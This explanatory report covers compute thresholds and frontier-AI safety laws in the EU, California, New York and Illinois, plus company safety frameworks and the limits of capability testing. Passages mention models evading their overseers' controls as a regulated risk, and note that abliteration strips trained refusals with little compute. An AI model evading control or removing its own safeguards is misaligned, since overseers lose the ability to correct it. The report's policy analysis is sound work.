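The provider may argue in its notice that its model is an exception. It has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark results. Safeguards do not count, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. They end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

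A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the same amount of compute should become easier to excuse as the frontier advances. A developer notifying a model of Llama's size today would have a much better case than Meta would have had in 2024.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria, which include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission could use its power to designate in a case like Heron's successor, but only if somebody notices the model.

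A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, but a model above it is not presumed to be. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it.

### The American line is a definition

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was set in the United States by Executive Order 14110, which also created the register of large computing clusters. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the model weights, and share the results of red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The order has since been revoked, but state law still uses the same threshold.

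SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold cannot win an exemption by arguing that the model is harmless, and no official can designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators excluded models below the threshold in response to the bill's opponents.

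California then divides frontier developers by revenue. All of them must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and report to the state on the risks of internal use. A developer below the compute threshold has none of these duties, whatever its revenue. Meta earns far more than $500 million, but a company with the same revenue would be exempt if its biggest model were Llama 3.1 405B.

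New York's original bill required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

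Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two numbers and adds a yearly outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws together as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all three states.

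| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government; report on security of the weights and red-teaming | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ (presumption), or designation | Notify; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against cyberattack | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
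| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | All: model reports, incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
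| Illinois Act | Same as California | As in New York, but with a filing fee; large developers also need a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

Only the EU now requires a company to announce a training run because of its size. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement before they develop a frontier model, but the statement only has to give the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. In California, a developer may not have to publish anything about a particular model until releasing it.

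### Heim and Koessler's case for thresholds

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defend it as the best first filter available, mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Capability tests require an existing model, and user counts require one already in use, but a regulator can learn how much compute a training run will use early enough to ask the developer to protect the model's weights during the run.

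A training compute threshold also takes little extra work to apply. A company planning a run that costs millions of dollars already has to estimate the compute for its own budget, and the regulator can ask for that estimate. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less useful, but with a given training method it cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Heim and Koessler regard these improvements as ordinary progress, not evasion.

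Another argument for compute thresholds is that outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. A cloud provider can confirm the figure from billing records, without seeing the customer's code or data. So far, though, regulators have relied on companies' own figures, and a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to confirm them. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law, with a preference for ones that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

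Finally, a threshold spares small developers, because compute costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few university groups could pay even the smaller sum, but plenty of start-ups could, and the price was halving roughly every two years. The states' higher threshold and revenue test give small companies more protection. But revenue is a poor indicator of how capable a model is or how much money its developer has. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a model with well over 10²⁶ operations and face only the lighter duties.

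## Whether training compute tracks risk

All the thresholds in force are based on the assumption that a model that took more compute to train is more likely to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute lowers the model's error in training (its "loss"), lower loss brings more capability, and more capability brings more risk. They still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because none of the three links is perfect. As a hypothetical example, if each link had a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

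### The three links

The link from compute to loss has the best evidence, in the form of the scaling laws. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one, where *C* is training compute and *L* is loss:

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 / *C*^0.155

A model trained with 10²⁵ operations has a loss of about 1.84, and one trained with 10²⁶ has a loss of about 1.80. Ten times the compute therefore removes roughly 30% of the loss above 1.7, which is the lowest loss that more compute can approach.

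Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, but regulators are concerned with what the model can do. To relate loss to ability, Gundlach and colleagues compared models' loss with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and fitted an S-shaped curve. As loss falls, scores barely move at first, then climb fast, then level off. The same small drop in loss can therefore raise scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on where a model is on the curve. Heim and Koessler add that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of those tasks performance improved again with still larger models.

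The link from capability to risk depends heavily on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse AI, whether an ability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes when something fails. More capability can also reduce some risks. A more accurate model fails less often, but people rely on it more, so its failures do more damage. Heim and Koessler found no data to show which effect is larger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the main reason to expect risk to rise anyway, which is that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones.

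### Hooker's objection

The best-known criticism of this reasoning is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, concluded that the thresholds governments had set were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

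These comparisons are weaker evidence against using compute than they seem. Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a very large amount of text can still use a lot of compute. The losing models are also older than the winners, so the comparisons mostly show progress over time, and don't show that compute is a bad way to rank models of the same age. None of the four models appears on the research institute Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

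Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws reliably predict loss, she points out, but results on actual tasks are often erratic, and a published "law" may rest on fewer than 100 models. Writing code is an exception, since it improves fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. A regulator can expect a larger model to be better overall without knowing what it will be better at, which gives little support to any particular compute threshold. Hooker found no justification for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ in any of the policies that used them. When she wrote, no model in use exceeded the American threshold, so the rule could only address future harms, and she wanted governments to state which ones.

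The relationship between compute and risk also varies by field. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold by a factor of six but did not seem any riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. A model that serves many languages needs extra compute for each one, so a single threshold can penalise its developer for supporting more languages, which has little to do with risk.

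Hooker's criticism that the law defined FLOP too loosely now applies mainly to the American state laws, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines settled several of the questions she raised.

### More ability from less training compute

Hooker's essay runs together several ways to gain ability without adding much training compute. They have different consequences for regulators.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leading company whose spending grows more than threefold a year. Both benefit equally from better algorithms and chips. They use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms make a given amount of compute go 2.8 times as far each year, and chips also give about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. The gap in loss between the two developers' models widens at first, then narrows, because extra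 compute improves the leader's model less and less. With their main numbers, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was last enough to train a leading model. With an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

If this is right, a compute threshold will gradually stop separating strong models from weak ones. But Gundlach and colleagues assume that both developers train on the same kind of human text. They are unsure whether their result holds when models learn from their own practice or from synthetic data, and frontier developers now do a lot of both. They also checked the result against real models, using parameter counts as a proxy for training compute, but the check was inconclusive.

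Distillation is quicker, since it copies abilities from a model that has already been trained. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, notes that a distilled model could be nearly as capable as the original with less than 10²⁵ operations, though the EU could still classify it as posing systemic risk on other evidence, such as benchmark results. If one company trains both models, the regulator at least knows about the larger one, but an outsider who distils someone else's model may never have crossed any threshold.

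Later training can also take very little compute. *Thomson* (2026) documents a project that adapted existing frontier models through continued training. This took about 4.6 × 10²³ operations for the larger model, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Retraining a smaller model to change its values took far less, 49.4 chip-hours in total. That included a trial of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, which used eight chips for 15 minutes. Such a change adds little ability but can add a lot of risk, so ability no longer tracks risk, even though compute still tracks ability.

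Heim and Koessler doubt that improvements made after training will let a model match those several generations ahead of it. Some of these methods work better on larger models, so they make models more capable across the board without changing their ranking much. A regulator could allow for these improvements by setting the compute threshold at about a tenth of the level it would otherwise choose.

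Inference compute is the most awkward case, because none of it counts towards the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answered at once, but might take only 10²⁴ if the model could reason for longer and make repeated attempts. These numbers are illustrative, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar hypothesis, that doubling either training or inference compute makes up for halving the other. None of the laws and codes that Ansari examined imposes a duty based on inference compute. Hooker adds that search tools and the ability to read whole books at once also improve a model with little or no extra training compute.

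The measured trends favour inference. According to Epoch AI's summary of its main findings, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The shift towards inference has also made training compute harder for outsiders to estimate. Epoch estimates many models' training compute from their benchmark scores, but it does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because long reasoning may change how scores relate to training compute.

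### Two drifts in opposite directions

Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁵ operations, which is also the amount needed for some dangerous ability, and a regulator sets its threshold there. Each year, better methods halve the compute needed for that ability, while the largest runs grow fivefold, about the rate Epoch AI has measured for frontier language models since 2020 (four- to sixfold).

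| Years later | Compute needed for the same ability | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, the regulator must lower the threshold to an eighth of its original value to keep covering the dangerous ability, but raise it 125-fold to keep covering only the frontier. The two thresholds, which started out equal, are then a thousandfold apart. This assumes that the compute needed for the ability halves each year, which is cautious. At Ho and colleagues' rate, it would fall to about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time.

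Growth in frontier training compute is hard to track. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Its September 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The lack of a larger known run since then may reflect what companies now disclose more than what they train.

Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold either way. It would have to fall no faster than algorithms improve. It could fall more slowly, or even rise, if defenders gain as much from AI as attackers, if society learns to manage the older dangers, or if regulators find that some models they covered as a precaution are harmless. When cheaper chips halve the cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations, the run is no less dangerous, but more developers can afford it. A regulator that raises the threshold for this reason accepts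 more risk in return for less work, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the AI Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" confuses the two.

A single compute threshold cannot both single out the most advanced models and guard against a fixed danger for long. The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which points towards a higher threshold, and Ansari's earlier review of hardware reports that Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶. A government concerned mainly with a fixed danger, such as help with a known type of weapon, would have to lower the threshold, and would soon be regulating university laboratories.

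### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and 22 more that it thinks took fewer but may have reached that level. The list stops in mid-2025, so the true number in December 2026 must be higher. It also leaves out fine-tuned variants.

Even this count is partly guesswork. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision". When Epoch tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Epoch warns that estimates marked "speculative" in its wider database may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. Regulators should have better information, since developers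 must notify them of models that meet the threshold, but outsiders cannot easily check which developers should have done so.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The median forecast for models above 10²⁶ FLOP is 81. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute that developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to grow every year, and they worry that governments will run short of staff to oversee them all.

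Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts from the largest training run, projecting how much companies will invest in it, how much computing the money will buy and how long the run will last. It then assumes that other models are distributed below the largest one as they have been in the past, and samples from that distribution to count how many exceed a threshold. The median forecast is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off and rises to 528 if it booms. The two forecasts agree fairly well, although both rely on the same kind of historical data.

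Counting models probably overstates the regulator's workload. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Much of what a regulator needs to know, such as how a company protects its weights, is the same for all of that company's models.

### How crude a first filter can be

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that she overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter, which only has to select models for testing.

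Calling the compute threshold a first filter answers only half of the objection. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter lets in, with some wasted work, but nobody runs those tests on a dangerous model that it leaves out. Distillation, retraining that takes little compute, and inference compute all lead to this second kind of error.

A better reply is that a compute threshold can give regulators early warning. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, concedes that small models sometimes beat large ones. But it observes that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. If so, a dangerous ability would appear in models above the threshold before it appeared in models below it. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking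 skill fits this pattern because it came at the frontier, though that alone does not show that compute caused it. A warning also does not stop the ability from spreading later to models below the threshold.

How crude a compute threshold can acceptably be depends on the duties it triggers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a critical newsletter article, accepts thresholds as a way to ensure that a few leading companies talk to the government, but expects them to fail as a basis for rules that impose real costs on developers. Heim and Koessler would partly agree, since they want only low-cost and reversible duties to depend on compute alone. Their defence of thresholds weakens as a legislature adds more duties that depend on compute alone.

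Good drafting can fix some of the omissions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) defends thresholds as simple but imprecise. It identifies four loopholes, as listed by Ansari: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. A law could close most of the first three by counting the compute that went into every model the developer started from, as the EU already does for merged models. This would be hard on small firms that build on a large open-weight model, unless the law also exempted minor changes. No way of counting training compute will close the fourth, because the extra compute is used after training.

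The EU can also designate individual models as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a model of protein biology that took 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The paper bases its argument on other legal criteria, including the type of data the model takes in and produces. Such exceptions suit biology because a compute threshold low enough to cover specialised biological tools would also cover many laboratories. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that these tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models.

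### Other triggers

Regulators could replace or supplement a fixed amount of compute with something else.

| Trigger | What it covers well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | Very large runs, before they start | Capable models made cheaply |
| Compute relative to the largest run | The current frontier | Older dangers that have become cheap |
| Number of users | Models whose failures would affect many people | Internal models and rare but severe misuse |
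| Size of the company | All of a large developer's models, including internal ones | Small developers with one dangerous model |
| Inference-time measures | Use through commercial services | Models that people run on their own hardware |
| Tested capability | Dangerous skills, however the model got them | Anything before testing, and skills nobody tests for |

Relative thresholds would keep the number of new models covered each year from growing. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker prefers a percentile threshold. She would examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with tests of particular risks. Her precedent is the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income so that it moves with incomes.

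Under both designs, a developer planning a run would need to know what its competitors are doing, which companies keep secret. One very large run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt every other developer. With Grok 4 as the largest run, a factor-of-ten rule would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. Only four of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch's list are clearly above that, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are not among them. Under a percentile rule, companies could also lower everyone's chance of selection by releasing many small models.

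User numbers measure how far the effects of a failure would reach. The AI Act already uses them as one criterion for designation, and presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a dangerous model can have very few users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so it would have ranked far below an ordinary chatbot by this measure.

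A legislature could also put the duties on companies above a certain size, measured by revenue or by spending on AI research. The duties would then cover distilled models, heavily retrained models and systems that reason for hours, regardless of how the company made them. A size test also suits duties that concern the organisation, such as protecting whistleblowers. The state laws do not gain this wider coverage, because their revenue test applies only above the compute threshold. A test based on company size alone would burden large firms that build nothing dangerous and miss small laboratories that do build dangerous systems.

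Inference-time measures apply while people are using a model. Ansari's 2026 study rated 20 measures for monitoring use, verifying what a provider is running, or restricting it, and found that commercial products already contain the technical basis for 15. This result is more encouraging than Ansari's for controls on chips, but it assumes that the company running the model cooperates. No measure was adequate against a capable state running a model for itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Privacy is a bigger problem for these measures than for those applied during training, because the regulator or the provider would see what individual people ask. Inference-time measures also do not identify which models should concern a regulator, so they need a separate trigger.

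Tested capability is the most direct trigger, and Heim and Koessler regard it as a better guide to risk than compute. They think estimates of the risk itself would be better still, but consider the methods too immature to be the sole basis for a decision. They also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. This would correct for one of the two drifts, but it would require measuring how much each developer's private methods had improved. Capability tests require a model to test, specialist staff and a decision about which abilities to look for. Their results can also become outdated when users connect the model to a new tool, as happened with Heron.

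## What a safety standard for a frontier model contains

When a model such as Heron crosses a threshold of compute or tested capability, its developer takes on duties that a safety standard has to specify. But people use "standard" for at least four kinds of document, and some of the argument over whether AI has safety standards yet comes from confusing them.

### Four kinds of standard

A management-process standard concerns how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible for it, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes. Outside auditors can certify that the company does this. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published earlier that year, covers similar ground and is voluntary. *These three states laid the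 foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, calls the NIST framework the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk, which somewhat understates the standing of ISO/IEC 42001. The article also reports that NIST is updating the framework.

A company can follow both documents faithfully and still build a dangerous model, because neither limits what the model may be able to do.

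A test method explains how to measure one property of a model, in enough detail for two laboratories to get roughly the same answer. A performance requirement sets the result that counts as a pass. Car safety rules contain both. They specify the speed of the crash and the type of barrier, and they limit the force on the dummy's head. A company's safety framework differs from both because the company sets the rules for itself.

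The sentences in this table are invented, but each is typical of its kind.

| Kind of document | What it might require about cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Management process | "The company shall make a senior manager responsible for assessing whether its models could help with cyberattacks, and shall review the assessment every year." |
| Test method | "The tester shall give the model a command line and 300 attempts at the reference network, and shall record every attempt that ends in control of the main server." |
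| Performance requirement | "With its safeguards switched on, the model shall take control of the main server in fewer than 1% of attempts." |
| Company framework | "If a model can attack well-defended systems without human help, we will release it only to customers whose identity we have checked." |

Only the performance requirement would let a regulator tell Heron's developer that the model had failed, and that requirement is useless without the test method. Frontier AI has process standards, many company frameworks and plenty of tests, but it has few tests that everybody runs the same way and hardly any performance requirements.

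### One safety framework, step by step

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is short and fairly typical. Its treatment of cyberattacks shows how the parts fit together.

A safety standard begins with risk domains. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A domain qualifies only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

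Each domain has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. One way to reach Critical is to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. These definitions contain no numbers, and people could disagree about whether a given network was "reasonably" well defended.

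The next step is evaluation. Staff can run automated tests often, which gives an early sign that a model may be near a threshold. Human experts then assess the model more fully, which is slower and more expensive. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, uses all this evidence to judge whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold.

The required safeguards depend on the model's capability level. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. Safeguards against misuse can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how customers use it, restricting some abilities to trusted users, and protecting the weights from theft. If a model is rated Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development.

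The advisory group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI went through these steps in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the High threshold in that domain. As a precaution, it treated the system as High and released it with the corresponding safeguards. Crossing a threshold in this kind of framework therefore usually changes the conditions of a release rather than stopping it, much as the regulator's grade did for Heron.

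The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has really changed and say publicly that it is relaxing its requirements. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little once a similarly dangerous system is available elsewhere. But if several companies adopt the same clause, each could weaken its requirements in response to the others.

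Other frameworks share most of these elements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts, including state bills, the EU's Code of Practice, a proposal by Anthropic and the commitments leading AI companies made around a 2024 summit in Seoul. All nine include four elements: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal omitted measures to protect model weights, since every other text has some.

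A framework sets a minimum that a company can exceed, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview. That was cautious, but it also means the written thresholds missed a model that Anthropic considered too risky for general release.

### How a standard gains legal force in Europe

The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk are broadly worded, and CSIS notes that they give no detail on how to comply. European product law usually supplies that detail through harmonised standards.

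The law states a goal in general terms. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies to write a technical standard for meeting it, and publishes a reference to the finished text in the EU's *Official Journal*. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does so gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must treat it as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. For many ordinary products, the manufacturer can then declare conformity itself. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, argues that the AI Act largely follows this product-safety template, but that general-purpose AI is more of a service and does not fit it.

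The Commission's first request to the standards bodies, in 2023, concerned high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, and left general-purpose models for later. Until a harmonised standard for those models exists, a developer can rely on the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025, and in August the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that it was adequate. If a company signs the code, the Commission will mainly check whether the company keeps to it, although signing does not bring the formal presumption of conformity. A company that does not sign must demonstrate some other adequate way of complying.

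By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta and xAI, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

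The safety and security chapter has ten commitments and is structured much like the Preparedness Framework. A developer writes a framework, identifies the risks of each model, and defines risk tiers by measurable capabilities. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the European market.

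The report to the AI Office is the main advance on voluntary practice, because an official can now ask a company why it set a tier where it did. But the company still chooses the tier. The chapter is mostly a process standard under which a regulator reads the company's documents, and it contains no performance requirement like the one in the table.

The code may also gain some force outside Europe. An Illinois bill, separate from the one that became law, would let a developer meet its duty to write a safety protocol by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

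### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter than anything in Europe. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a kind of performance requirement, but the bill set no test method or numerical threshold. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and imposed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

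The industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which emphasised transparency.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, partly because of the fight over SB 1047, the next round of state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025, dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its duties on computing clusters.

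SB 53 kept a duty on large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. These include how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when tests show a danger, how it reviews those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from internal use, such as a model evading its overseers' controls. The developer must review the framework every year. It may redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

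Another of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. This gives future standards a way into the law without a new statute. If NIST published a good test method for cyberattack skills next year, every large developer would have to explain whether and how it used the method. A developer that hadn't used it might be embarrassed to say so, but might still be complying with the law.

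A developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, which only just counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

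New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but an amendment in March 2026 replaced the original text with one built like California's. According to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A page of general principles might satisfy California's wording but would be harder to defend under New York's. The act also has a section on rulemaking, according to the New York State Legislature's list of its contents, so officials may be able to specify their expectations further.

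Illinois copied the ten topics and moved quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the first Senate amendment on May 11, 2026, a Senate vote of 52 to 5 on May 21, and a House vote of 110 to 0 on May 27. Summaries of risk assessments must be machine-readable so that outsiders can check a developer's claims more easily. The penalty for repeat violations can reach $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a yearly audit of whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including its own framework.

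In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. To Dunne, the laws seem designed as a set, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, circulated a draft bill that would adopt much of the same template nationally and override other state law.

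The laws cover a narrow set of risks. The Illinois text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits *without meaningful human oversight*, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

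Under SB 53, a model that gives a human hacker expert step-by-step help does not clearly count, although similar help with a biological weapon does. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of people, but it covers models that help people carry out cyberattacks at scale. A company therefore cannot assume that its existing policy matches the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its older voluntary one.

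### The measurement problem

All these frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do, and these tests are less reliable than the word "threshold" suggests, partly because of chance. A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each task, but cyberattack simulations are slow and expensive to repeat. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack. This is important evidence that the model can carry out the attack, but a very rough measure of how often it would succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

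A run of failures is also less reassuring than it looks. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate *p* that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly *p* = 3/*n* when *n* is large. Ten failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of 26%. To rule out a rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures and no successes.

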